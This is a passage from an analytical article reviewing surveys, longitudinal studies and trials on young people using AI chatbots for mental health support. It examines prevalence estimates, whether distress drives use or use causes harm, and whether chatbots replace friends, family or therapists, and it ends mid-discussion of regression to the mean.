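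| Healthy Minds Study, in Neuroscience News | 2024–2025 | US college students | Using generative AI for mental health support | 18% |
| RAND, in McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% (24.1% at ages 18–21) |
| Rutgers and Harvard | Published November 2026 | 1,500 people aged 18–24 | Ever used a chatbot for mental health support | 34.1% |
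| George Mason University, in Open Minds | December 2025 | 507 people aged 18 and over | Using chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
| Pew Research Center, in McBain and colleagues | 2025 | Teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI chatbot, for anything | 64% |
| Common Sense Media, in McBain and colleagues | By August 2026 | Teenagers | Ever used AI chatbots as "companions" | 72% |

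The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If 64% of teenagers had ever used a chatbot for any purpose, 72% cannot have used one as a companion, unless the surveys covered different teenagers, took place at different times or defined "chatbot" differently. McBain and colleagues suggest that such figures may reflect different definitions of what counts.

Their other example is an AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That figure is small partly because it covers only the most serious cases and partly because it counts messages instead of people. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages a week, and ten of them say in one message that they feel low. Then 10% of the people have mentioned their mental health, but only 0.2% of the messages are about it.

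Definitions probably also explain much of the George Mason result, because "manage stress" covers far more than seeking mental health advice. A father who is overwhelmed and has ChatGPT plan a week of dinners could truthfully say that it helps him manage stress, even if he has never told it how he feels. The period covered cannot explain the high figure, because Open Minds describes people who "use" chatbots for these needs, and they should if anything be a smaller group than those who have ever done so.

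Chance cannot explain the difference either, since a sample of 507 people has a margin of error of only about 4.3 points. Age might explain it if the heaviest users were somewhat older than the people RAND surveyed. Open Minds reports that 80% of respondents aged 25 to 34 "had used this technology", but that could mean using chatbots for any purpose. If the sample matched the population's age mix, only about 85 respondents would have been in that age group, giving a margin of error of eight or nine points.

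The figures for daily use are even further apart. About 15% in the George Mason poll reported using chatbots for these needs every day. In RAND's survey a month earlier, 5.8% of users did so daily or almost daily, which is 1.1% of all respondents. Even if the 15% refers only to users, it comes to 8% of adults, about seven times RAND's figure. It would be surprising if adults in general used chatbots this way so much more than teenagers and students do. The gap seems more likely to come from a broad question, a sample with many heavy users of AI, or both. The 53.6% is therefore weak evidence that half of Americans get mental health support from a chatbot.

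Some surveys also take their percentage from a smaller group. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The share of all adults would be lower, because people who never use AI drop out of the calculation:

share of everyone = share who use AI × share of those users who use it for support

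RAND asked its main question only of people who had used a chatbot, but reported the result as a share of all respondents. Its November figures imply that about 16% of those under 18 had sought mental health advice from one. If 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot, as Pew found, that 16% is about a quarter of teenage chatbot users. Either figure would be accurate in a headline, but a quarter is much closer to Gawel's "nearly a third."

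Estimates also vary by country and by how a survey frames the subject. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports use by nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England, less than a quarter of RAND's lower figure.

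## Why users report more depression and anxiety

In the Rutgers and Harvard survey, chatbot use was linked to symptoms of depression (odds ratio 2.29) and anxiety (1.88), probably mostly because people who already feel bad look for support. Studies that followed the same people over time support that explanation more than the idea that chatbots cause harm. But there are few such studies, and they mostly cover older adults, younger teenagers or other uses of AI.

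### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that distress leads people to chatbots, and the survey's wording almost guarantees that this accounts for some of the difference. Respondents counted as users only if they had sought advice or support with mental health difficulties, which people without such difficulties have little reason to do. Similarly, people who took a painkiller last month will report more headaches than people who didn't, mostly because headaches lead people to take painkillers, though taking them too often can also cause headaches. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on teenagers, describes a "compensatory use" model, in which people turn to technology for comfort or company that they lack elsewhere.

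Chatbots could also make people feel worse. Yusen Zhai, who led the University of Florida study, describes a loop in which a worried person asks a chatbot for reassurance, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again. A search engine mostly returns links, but a chatbot answers every follow-up question, so the loop can go on all evening. Zhai thinks this could reinforce rumination and health anxiety. Chatbots may also reduce the time users spend with other people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a vicious circle in which people with few friends take up AI companions, see even less of other people and become lonelier. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this, finding that a two-week break from AI assistants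 slightly reduced loneliness.

Third, something else may cause both the symptoms and the chatbot use. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists loneliness, a shortage of clinicians and gaps in insurance among the reasons people turn to chatbots, and each of these could also keep someone depressed. Two students might become depressed in the same week. One might see a counsellor within days and recover before the survey, while the other is still depressed, on a waiting list and talking to ChatGPT at night. The survey would record one depressed user and one healthy non-user, although the real difference between them is access to care.

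Some evidence links isolation to both chatbot use and emotional problems. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, about 21% of 39,761 Ontario school students had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. Those students were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated.

Statisticians have a formula for how strong a shared cause would have to be to explain a link entirely. If users are RR times as likely as non-users to have symptoms, the minimum strength is

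RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If 43% of users and 25% of non-users had symptoms, as in the earlier hypothetical example, RR would be about 1.7 and the result about 2.8. To explain the whole difference, loneliness, for instance, would have to be at least 2.8 times as common among users as among non-users and make symptoms at least 2.8 times as likely, beyond anything the researchers adjusted for. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Those would be strong links for a single factor, but loneliness, money worries and lack of treatment often occur together. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that genetics, personality, stress and social support interact in mental illness, so no single factor is likely to explain it.

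Heavy screen use may also contribute to both chatbot use and depression. Someone who is on their phone until three in the morning may sleep badly, feel low and have a chatbot within reach. *Does depression drive technology overuse or vice-versa?*, which surveyed Chinese university students four times, found that total daily technology use and depression each predicted the other.

Finally, the link could come partly from how people answer surveys. Reluctance to disclose would have to be extreme to produce the whole link by itself, but misjudgment may also contribute. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use* that people with depression overestimate their use of technology, which creates false correlations.

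### Why the survey cannot separate them

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young adults, 300 have significant depressive symptoms. Of those 300, 40% use a chatbot for support because they feel bad, and 22.5% of the other 700 also use one. The chatbots neither help nor harm anyone.

| Invented example | Symptoms | No symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | 158 | 278 |
| Non-users | 180 | 542 | 722 |
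| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Overall use is about 28%, and the odds ratio is (120 × 542) ÷ (158 × 180), or about 2.3. Both are very close to the survey's figures.

But a harmful effect could produce the same table. Suppose users and non-users start out alike, with symptoms in about a quarter of each group, so that 69 users have symptoms and 209 don't. If using a chatbot then makes 51 of the 209 depressed, 120 of the 278 users will have symptoms at the time of the survey. A helpful effect could also produce the table, if many more of the users were depressed to begin with.

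| Invented history | Users with symptoms at first | Effect of chatbot use | Users with symptoms at the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress leads to use | 120 | None | 120 |
| Use causes symptoms | 69 | 51 more develop symptoms | 120 |
| Both | 95 | 25 more develop symptoms | 120 |
| Distress leads to use, and use helps | 170 | 50 recover | 120 |

The history in which harm from chatbots explains the whole difference is less believable than the mixed one. It would require chatbots to make about one in four previously healthy users depressed, and to raise the share of all young adults with symptoms from 25% to 30%. That would be a very large effect for something that RAND's figures suggest most users do rarely. The mixed history requires chatbots to harm about one in seven healthy users, or fewer if more of the early users were already distressed.

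Misremembering could also produce the figures in the table, but only if it were very common. If 22.5% of the people with symptoms had used a chatbot, the same share as everyone else, more than a fifth of those who hadn't would have to report a conversation that never took place. Ferguson's point about overestimating is more convincing for questions about hours of use than for a yes-or-no question about the past month.

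Adjusting the odds ratio cannot distinguish between these histories. Neither can starting from the symptoms and asking who uses chatbots, as Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues did in the study behind Gawel's "nearly a third". *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint that appears to report the same study, found that 29.3% of the 584 participants had turned to AI for support, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. Distress was the main predictor of use, but "predictor" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean that the distress came first. In the 1,000-person table, the odds of symptoms are 2.3 times as high among users as among non-users. The odds of chatbot use are also 2.3 times as high among people with symptoms as among people without them, because both calculations use the same four numbers.

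In the preprint, people who worry about being abandoned (attachment anxiety) were more likely to use AI for support, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress. People who are uncomfortable relying on others (attachment avoidance) used it less than others with the same level of distress. These results fit better with the idea that people use chatbots because they are upset and want support than with the idea that chatbots mainly attract people who would rather avoid emotional closeness.

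### What other one-time surveys add

If chatbots lowered people's mood regardless of the topic, people who used them for work should feel worse too. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. In April and May 2025, 20,847 American adults reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Among the 10.3% who used AI at least daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of scoring that high.

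Personal use was associated with scores about 0.3 points higher on the 27-point scale, while use for work or school had no significant link with symptoms, so the reason for using AI seems to matter. We would expect this pattern if distress leads people to use chatbots, since few people write reports with ChatGPT because they are depressed, but also if only emotional conversations do harm. "Personal" use is also a broad category that includes both looking for a recipe and seeking help during a panic attack. David Harley of the British Psychological Society told the Science Media Centre that dividing use into personal, work and school was not very informative, because it doesn't show whether people wanted emotional advice or help with their writing style.

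*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, divided generative AI use more finely, into eight purposes. Overall use had no link with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (a standardised coefficient of 0.039), but the coefficients for writing help (0.060) and programming (0.057) were larger. Perhaps students who are behind with their coursework are both more stressed and more likely to ask for help with an essay. The model explained only 3.8% of the variation in symptoms without the eight purposes and 5.9% with them.

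Several other details in the study by Perlis and colleagues bear on the competing explanations:

- Heavier use did not go with more symptoms at the top of the scale. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher and those who used it several times a day 0.86 points higher. A harmful effect would normally grow with the amount of use, although these two estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.
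- Frequency of AI use had no correlation with frequency of social media use, and accounting for social media did not change the link with depression. This makes heavy screen use a less likely explanation.
- Daily users were richer than other people: 34.2% had a household income of at least $100,000, compared with 18.3% of the rest. Lack of money for treatment is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link with general AI use, though it could still matter for people who use chatbots in place of therapy.

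The link between frequent AI use and depression was significant among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, even though the abstract describes it as applying "particularly" to younger users. Only 214 people in the youngest group used AI daily. If about a third of that age group had symptoms, the odds ratio would have had to reach roughly 1.35 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a link as weak as the overall 1.29, though it probably would have detected one as strong as 2.29. Frequent AI use therefore seems to be a much weaker sign of depression in young adults than turning to a chatbot for support.

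Perlis and colleagues wrote that their data were consistent with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms causing AI use, or neither. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the different directions were "equally plausible". That claim goes slightly beyond the data. A one-time survey may fit several explanations equally well, but other evidence can make one of them more plausible.

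The University of Florida study, which used data from 2023 and 2024, covered younger people and a more specific use. About 52% of those who asked AI health questions screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of those who didn't. For depression, the figures were about 47% and 38%.

These percentages give unadjusted odds ratios of about 1.44 for anxiety and 1.45 for depression. After the researchers accounted for age, race and ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status, the ratios were 1.52 and 1.46. Adjustment did not weaken the link, which suggests that these differences in background don't explain it, but physical illness might. A 22-year-old with unexplained stomach pain has good reason both to ask ChatGPT about it and to be anxious, and adjusting for age and income doesn't account for the pain. Zhai suggested that distressed people may turn to AI as a first step towards help,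 and that repeated reassurance may then feed the worry of some of them.

### Studies that followed the same people

Researchers who measure the same people's symptoms and chatbot use twice, say in January and again in May, can fit two equations:

symptoms in May = a₁ + b₁ × (symptoms in January) + c₁ × (chatbot use in January)

chatbot use in May = a₂ + b₂ × (chatbot use in January) + c₂ × (symptoms in January)

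If c₁ is above zero, people who used chatbots more in January had more symptoms in May than others who felt equally bad in January. If c₂ is above zero, people with more symptoms in January went on to use chatbots more. Both can be true. Confounding is still possible, because a woman whose relationship is falling apart in January may start confiding in a chatbot weeks before she becomes depressed. Cases like hers would raise c₁ even though the break-up caused the depression.

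Two recent studies concern companionship. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American users of Character.AI. Two more looked at broader use. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) covers Japanese adults, and *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) again examined AI use and depression in American adults. The review by Nagata and colleagues also describes a study of dependence on AI among Chinese adolescents.

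| Study | People | Length | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, of whom 979 answered all four surveys | 12 months | Isolation predicted later chatbot use; use predicted later isolation on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 returned | About 12 months | Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being |
| *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* | 3,533 Japanese adults | 6 months | Seeking advice did not predict lower well-being through loneliness |
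| Perlis and colleagues | 19,099 US adults, of whom 3,109 returned | Under 7 months | Frequent AI use did not predict later depression |
| Chinese adolescents, in Nagata and colleagues | 3,843 adolescents | Two surveys | Symptoms predicted later AI dependence; dependence did not predict worse symptoms |

The adolescent study gives the clearest support for the idea that distress comes first. Nagata and colleagues go further, writing that symptoms appear to precede AI use more consistently than they follow it, but they cite only the adolescent study for this. Its participants were also only about 13 on average. Dependence is also different from use, since someone who asks ChatGPT for revision tips every day may still be able to make decisions without it.

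Folk and Dunn found the best evidence that the influence runs both ways. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated. But the study measured isolation with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Loneliness also differs from depression, and their participants were 40 years old on average.

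Zhang and colleagues' participants were closer in age to those in the Rutgers and Harvard survey, with a median age of 27 at the start. The effects they found were tiny, although their paper's title describes "sustained" companionship as predicting lower well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavier use then went with lower well-being. Through this indirect route, a typical difference in early use (one standard deviation) went with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

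The study lasted a year, but it also provides weaker evidence about the order of events than that length suggests. Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbot use lowers well-being by displacing time with other people. However, they measured time with other people only in the second survey, and compared it with chatbot use and well-being from that same survey. People who had become unhappy might equally have withdrawn from friends and turned to Character.AI. Everyone in the study was already a user at the start, and 63% dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The researchers adjusted statistically for measured differences between those who stayed and those who left, but not for unmeasured ones.

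The Japanese study shows that a link found in a one-time survey may not appear over time. At a single point, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being. Over six months, these uses did not predict lower well-being through greater loneliness. The abstract suggests that the effects may be short-term, but another possibility is that lonely people seek advice from ChatGPT and it makes little difference to them. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict a decline over time, which is hard to explain. This may be a false alarm, since the study covered seven kinds of use, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one.

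Perlis and colleagues' second study is the most direct test of whether AI use leads to depression. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers analyse survey data as though they came from a randomised trial. People who used AI at least several times a week served as the treatment group, and the researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble them as closely as possible at the start. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the comparison group on the PHQ-9 depression scale, with a 95% interval from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' conclusion that confounding may explain earlier findings from one-time surveys, which include their own.

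The result is reassuring about AI use in general, but less so about using chatbots for support. Only 16% of participants returned, and if people who became depressed were less likely to answer again, the study would have missed them. Zhao and colleagues also cite an analysis in which relationships or personal reflection came up in only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, so any effect of emotional conversations would be heavily diluted. The average could also hide harm to a minority. If one in ten frequent users got worse by five points, enough to go from mild to moderate depression, and the rest did not change, the average would rise by only 0.5 points, still inside the interval.

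## Whether chatbots replace family, friends and therapists

In Rutgers University's *AI Chatbots May Change How Young Adults Seek Mental Health Support*, Allem asks whether AI helps young adults through a difficult time or replaces chances to seek support from other people. The survey's results suggest that chatbot users have not given up on friends and family. They provide much less evidence about whether chatbots replace therapists, and they can't show what users would have done without a chatbot.

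The survey's answers about chatbots and family don't show whether a chatbot replaced family support or provided support that a person would otherwise have gone without. A student who told ChatGPT but not her family about her panic attacks would answer yes to the chatbot and no to family, whether she would otherwise have called her sister or told nobody.

Chatbots can replace friends for some users even if users are more likely than non-users to confide in a friend. Suppose 60% of users confide in a friend, compared with 50% of non-users, an odds ratio of 1.5. If 70% of all users would have confided in a friend without the chatbot, it has taken the friend's place for one user in ten.

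### Friends and family

Past-month users had 50% higher odds than non-users of turning to friends and 63% higher odds of turning to family. If most users had replaced people with chatbots, their odds would probably have been lower than non-users'. But users in this survey were also more distressed, and distressed people may seek more help of every kind.

Symptoms alone would probably not produce so large a difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 43% of users and 25% of non-users have significant depressive symptoms, and that symptoms double the chance of confiding in a friend, from 40% to 80%. Then about 57% of users and 50% of non-users would confide in a friend, an odds ratio of 1.34. Personality could account for some of the rest, since some people talk about their feelings more readily than others. The way the survey defined users could also contribute, since many non-users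 presumably had no problem to bring up with their mother.

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues at Syracuse University (2026) asked more directly where people turn for help. They surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in late October 2025, using a commercial online panel with quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity. The invitation did not mention AI, so the topic should not have attracted enthusiasts, but the researchers warn against treating their results as national estimates.

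In a typical week, 638 respondents (35.3%) used AI on at least one day to discuss or deal with mental health concerns, which the researchers defined broadly to include personal difficulties. The lead researcher, Ueda-Ballmer (2026), describes this as about one in three "young adults" in the essay *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support*, although nearly two-thirds of the respondents were 30 or older. Among the 658 respondents under 30, at least 162 (25%) did so, counting only those who had also seen a mental health professional. Respondents in their thirties had about 42% higher odds of using AI this way than those under 30.

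Respondents could name up to three sources of support they usually turn to. Far more named family (1,078 people) and friends (1,046) than generative AI tools (343) or chatbots for mental health support (111). The abstract describes nearly 60% as turning "first" to family and friends, but the counts for family and friends add up to more than the whole sample, so they must include second and third choices. At least 184 of the 638 weekly AI users did not name AI, which suggests they did not see it as a main source of support.

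People with nobody to confide in had slightly lower odds of using AI than everyone else, but the difference could easily be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.07).

A study of younger Americans suggests the opposite. Surgo Health, a company that collects data on health behaviour, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by telephone in October and November 2025, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). MacPhee and Sgaier's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* reports that 65% of those who used generative AI for their mental health said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Sgaier is Surgo Health's chief executive, and MacPhee heads the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that worked on the study.

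The two findings may be compatible, because Ueda and colleagues counted friends whereas Surgo asked for reasons. A 16-year-old can have five close friends and not trust any of them enough to say that she is making herself sick after meals. Age probably matters too, since an adult has had more time to find someone to confide in.

How often someone uses a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it has replaced anyone. Nearly half of the teenagers who used AI for emotional support said they used it more often than they turned to people, according to a 2026 Rithm Project report cited by Hopelab, an organisation that works on technology and young people's well-being. A boy who messages a chatbot every night and talks to his father on Sundays fits that description, even if he talked to his father just as often before he used the chatbot.

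The best evidence that chatbots replace some human contact comes from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people socialised more when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. But they gave up AI for every purpose, so the result may have little to do with emotional support.

### Therapists and other professionals

Хусаинов writes that chatbot users in the Rutgers and Harvard survey turned to specialists no more often than anyone else. The researchers found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and turning to specialists, which is a weaker claim because it does not rule out a real difference in either direction.

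If the researchers adjusted for symptoms, similar rates of care among equally distressed people would be mildly reassuring. Without that adjustment, similar rates would be worrying, because the group with more symptoms ought to be getting more care.

Suppose that 40% of people with significant depressive symptoms see a professional, that 10% of people without them do, and that chatbots make no difference. With the same hypothetical shares of people with symptoms as before, the rates of care would be:

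users: 0.43 × 40% + 0.57 × 10% = 22.9%

non-users: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%

If only 17.5% of users were seeing a professional, about 22 of the 405 would be missing care we would expect them to have. Chatbots might have drawn these users away from therapists, or the users might have turned to chatbots because they couldn't get a therapist. It may also be that nobody is missing care and the survey was too small to show it. In groups of this size, a true difference between 22.9% and 17.5% would fail to reach statistical significance about a third of the time.

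Two other surveys found that chatbot users were more likely than other people to be in touch with a professional. Ueda and colleagues asked whether people were currently seeing a mental health professional. McBain and colleagues, in a November 2025 survey for RAND, asked whether people had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. The table uses raw counts from both surveys.

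| Survey | AI users in contact with a professional | Other respondents in contact with one |
|---|---|---|
| Ueda and colleagues | 172 of 638 (27%) | 226 of 1,167 (19%) |
| McBain and colleagues | 54 of 184 (29%) | 170 of 808 (21%) |

Distress partly explains why people who see a mental health professional are more likely to use chatbots for support. In the Syracuse survey, people who screened positive for moderate to severe depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support (95% interval 1.36 to 2.15). But even after adjustment for symptoms, people currently seeing a professional had about twice the odds of using it as people who had never seen one. Perhaps both therapy and chatbots appeal to people who recognise that they have a problem and want to talk about it.

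Ueda and colleagues also asked AI users who had ever seen a professional whether they had gone more or less often since they started using AI. Of these 511 people, 28.4% said less often, 14.3% more often and 57.3% about the same. This is the most direct evidence that chatbots may be replacing therapists, but the paper's abstract and Ueda-Ballmer's essay both overstate it by describing the 28.4% as a share of all respondents who had seen a professional. That larger group has 1,267 people, most of whom did not use AI for support every week. The 145 people who reported fewer visits make up 11% of that group and 8% of the whole sample.

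The figure also lacks a baseline, because the researchers put the question only to AI users. Courses of therapy end, so many people who have never used a chatbot would also say they see a therapist less often than they did two years ago. Someone who finished treatment for panic attacks after starting to use ChatGPT would answer "less often", as would someone who quit therapy because ChatGPT was free.

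Breaking down the answers helps a little:

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing one (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users (428) | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Among people still in treatment, more said their visits to professionals had increased than decreased. But anyone who quit therapy for a chatbot would be in the second row, so the first row can't show whether chatbots replace therapists. The difference between heavy users and the rest is harder to dismiss. About half of the heavy users, plus or minus 11 percentage points, saw professionals less often.

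Respondents as a whole rated professionals above AI, by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale for a general mental health concern and by 2.0 points for suicidal thoughts. Heavy users, however, rated professionals and AI about equally for general concerns.

People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for support, but they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (95% interval 1.49 to 3.95). So if chatbots are replacing professionals for anyone, it may be for some of the people who need a professional most. But this evidence comes from only 99 heavy users, and the abstract's description of them as "regularly" spending hours on these conversations is exaggerated. Heavy users included anyone who used AI for support every day, however briefly, and at least 35 of the 99 spent no more than an hour a day on it.

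### People who have no other help

The largest study that covers chatbots alongside other sources of support found that few young people relied on AI alone. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) analysed a February to May 2025 survey of students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18. Okechukwu told Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, that news reports of young people coming to harm after heavy chatbot use had prompted the study.

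Of the 24,132 students, 662 (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Among those users, 92.1% had also received some other kind of support, and 46.1% had used health or social care services. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it.

The 92.1% includes students whose other help came only from websites or other online sources. The paper reports that 16.5% of users relied entirely on online support, so the other 83.5% had help from people. Only 52 students, or 7.9% of users, relied on AI alone.

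But the study can't detect a change within the year. A girl who saw a school counsellor in the autumn, stopped going and talked only to ChatGPT from January would count as using AI in addition to human help. The survey may also have missed some heavy users because it asked which kinds of mental health support students had accessed and listed chatbots beside clinics and websites. A boy who chats with Gemini about his worries every night may not have thought to tick the box. Okechukwu and colleagues accept that this approach may have produced a lower estimate of use than other surveys.

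In Surgo's survey, about a third of those who used AI for their mental health used it as a substitute for care. Lead researcher Shums Alikhan put the figure at 33% in an interview for Hepburn's *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*, while Vilcarino's *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (2026) reports 37%. Both are more than four times the English figure of 7.9%, but the Surgo and English studies defined substitution differently. Alikhan means people who did not go on to professional support. By that definition, the English figure would be about 54%, although some of those students had help from school staff.

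MacPhee and Sgaier describe roughly the same third as relying on AI as their "only source of support". That is a much stronger claim than saying they have no professional help, because someone who uses ChatGPT and doesn't see a professional may still talk to a friend.

Surgo's figure is also based on a small group. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people with mental health struggles used AI for support, whereas Alikhan gives 12% as a share of the whole sample. If she is right, about 160 people used AI for support. If the 12% applies only to those who had struggled, and they were half of the sample, the number was about 80, and the margin of error on "a third" would be about 10 points either way.

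Surgo's findings on barriers suggest that many of these young people had no professional help for a chatbot to replace. Young people were two to three times as likely to use AI for support if their caregivers had not helped when asked, or if they did not know that professional help was possible. For example, a 15-year-old might turn to ChatGPT after her parents refuse to find her a therapist. Users also reported trouble with cost and transport.

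The studies largely agree that chatbot users are more distressed than other people and that most of them also get help from people. They disagree on whether a lack of professional care leads people to chatbots. Surgo found that it does, while the Syracuse and RAND surveys found more chatbot use among people already in touch with professionals, and Ueda and colleagues found no consistent link with income. In Britain, NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that aims to prevent youth violence, found online support, which includes forums and apps as well as chatbots, especially common among those without in-person professional help. Okechukwu and colleagues found that nearly half of the students who used chatbots had formal care. They did not report the share among equally distressed students who didn't use chatbots,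 so the two British findings could both be correct.

Age may explain some of the disagreement among the American findings. A teenager often needs a parent to arrange and pay for an appointment and drive them there, while a 35-year-old with insurance can book one alone.

Ueda-Ballmer argues that access only partly explains why young adults turn to chatbots. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is free, open at all hours and available by text, yet young adults in the Syracuse survey were far more likely to mention AI than the lifeline as a possible source of support. Ueda-Ballmer suggests that talking to AI feels less risky than talking to a person. That seems plausible, but someone who is miserable after a break-up may not think a suicide line is meant for them, so the lifeline is not quite a fair comparison.

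### Whether chatbot users go on to professional care

Chatbots could also increase the use of professional care by suggesting it. In Surgo's survey, 59% of those who used AI for their mental health said it had encouraged them to seek professional help or crisis services, according to Vilcarino. Some of the rest may not have needed that encouragement, and the survey did not show how many people followed the advice.

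In the English study, 63.2% of users said they would have liked additional support, and the odds of saying so were about twice as high among students who had self-harmed or who often felt lonely. Okechukwu and colleagues describe chatbots as potentially "filling a gap without closing it". Among Surgo's respondents, 69% called AI helpful, but half felt neutral or negative about the support, so at least 19% gave both answers. One compared the support to putting a band-aid on a "giant gash". Neutral or negative experiences were more common among those who used AI in place of professional care.

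People who have seen a therapist often don't tell them about using chatbots for support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed applied psychology students at Thomas More University of Applied Sciences in Belgium. Of the 73 who had used chatbots for their mental health, 42 were in treatment or had been in the past, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the conversations. Some had probably finished therapy before they first used a chatbot. RAND's finding that 63.3% of young users had told nobody suggests that such secrecy is not limited to these students. A therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't correct a chatbot's bad advice or notice when a client has started taking problems to ChatGPT instead of to the next session.

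## What trials and safety tests show about chatbot support

Randomised trials can show whether talking to a chatbot makes people feel better or worse, which surveys can't. So far, trials suggest that chatbots built for treatment modestly reduce symptoms of depression over several weeks, compared with no treatment. Far fewer trials have tested ChatGPT for this, and its benefit looks smaller, if there is one. The trials are too small to rule out rare but serious harm, such as a dangerous reply to someone who is suicidal. Researchers look for such failures by testing chatbots' replies directly.

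### How random assignment helps

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the chatbot. In the earlier invented example, loneliness made harmless chatbots look harmful. If a computer had instead picked 500 of the 1,000 young adults at random to use a chatbot, each group would have had about 100 of the 200 lonely people (usually between 88 and 112). Insomnia, money worries, recent break-ups and anything the researchers never thought to measure would also have been split about evenly. Reverse causation is not a problem, because symptoms don't affect who gets the chatbot.

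Trials often report their results as a standardised difference, known as Cohen's d:

d = (average score with the chatbot − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

A negative d means fewer symptoms with the chatbot. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is about five points, a d of −0.4 is a difference of two points on the 27-point scale. With a d of −0.4, the average chatbot user would have fewer symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group.

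Without a comparison group, a treatment can look much better than it is. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate symptoms and used a chatbot designed for mental health. Within ten weeks their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, more than twice what most randomised trials find. But people tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean:

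expected later score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

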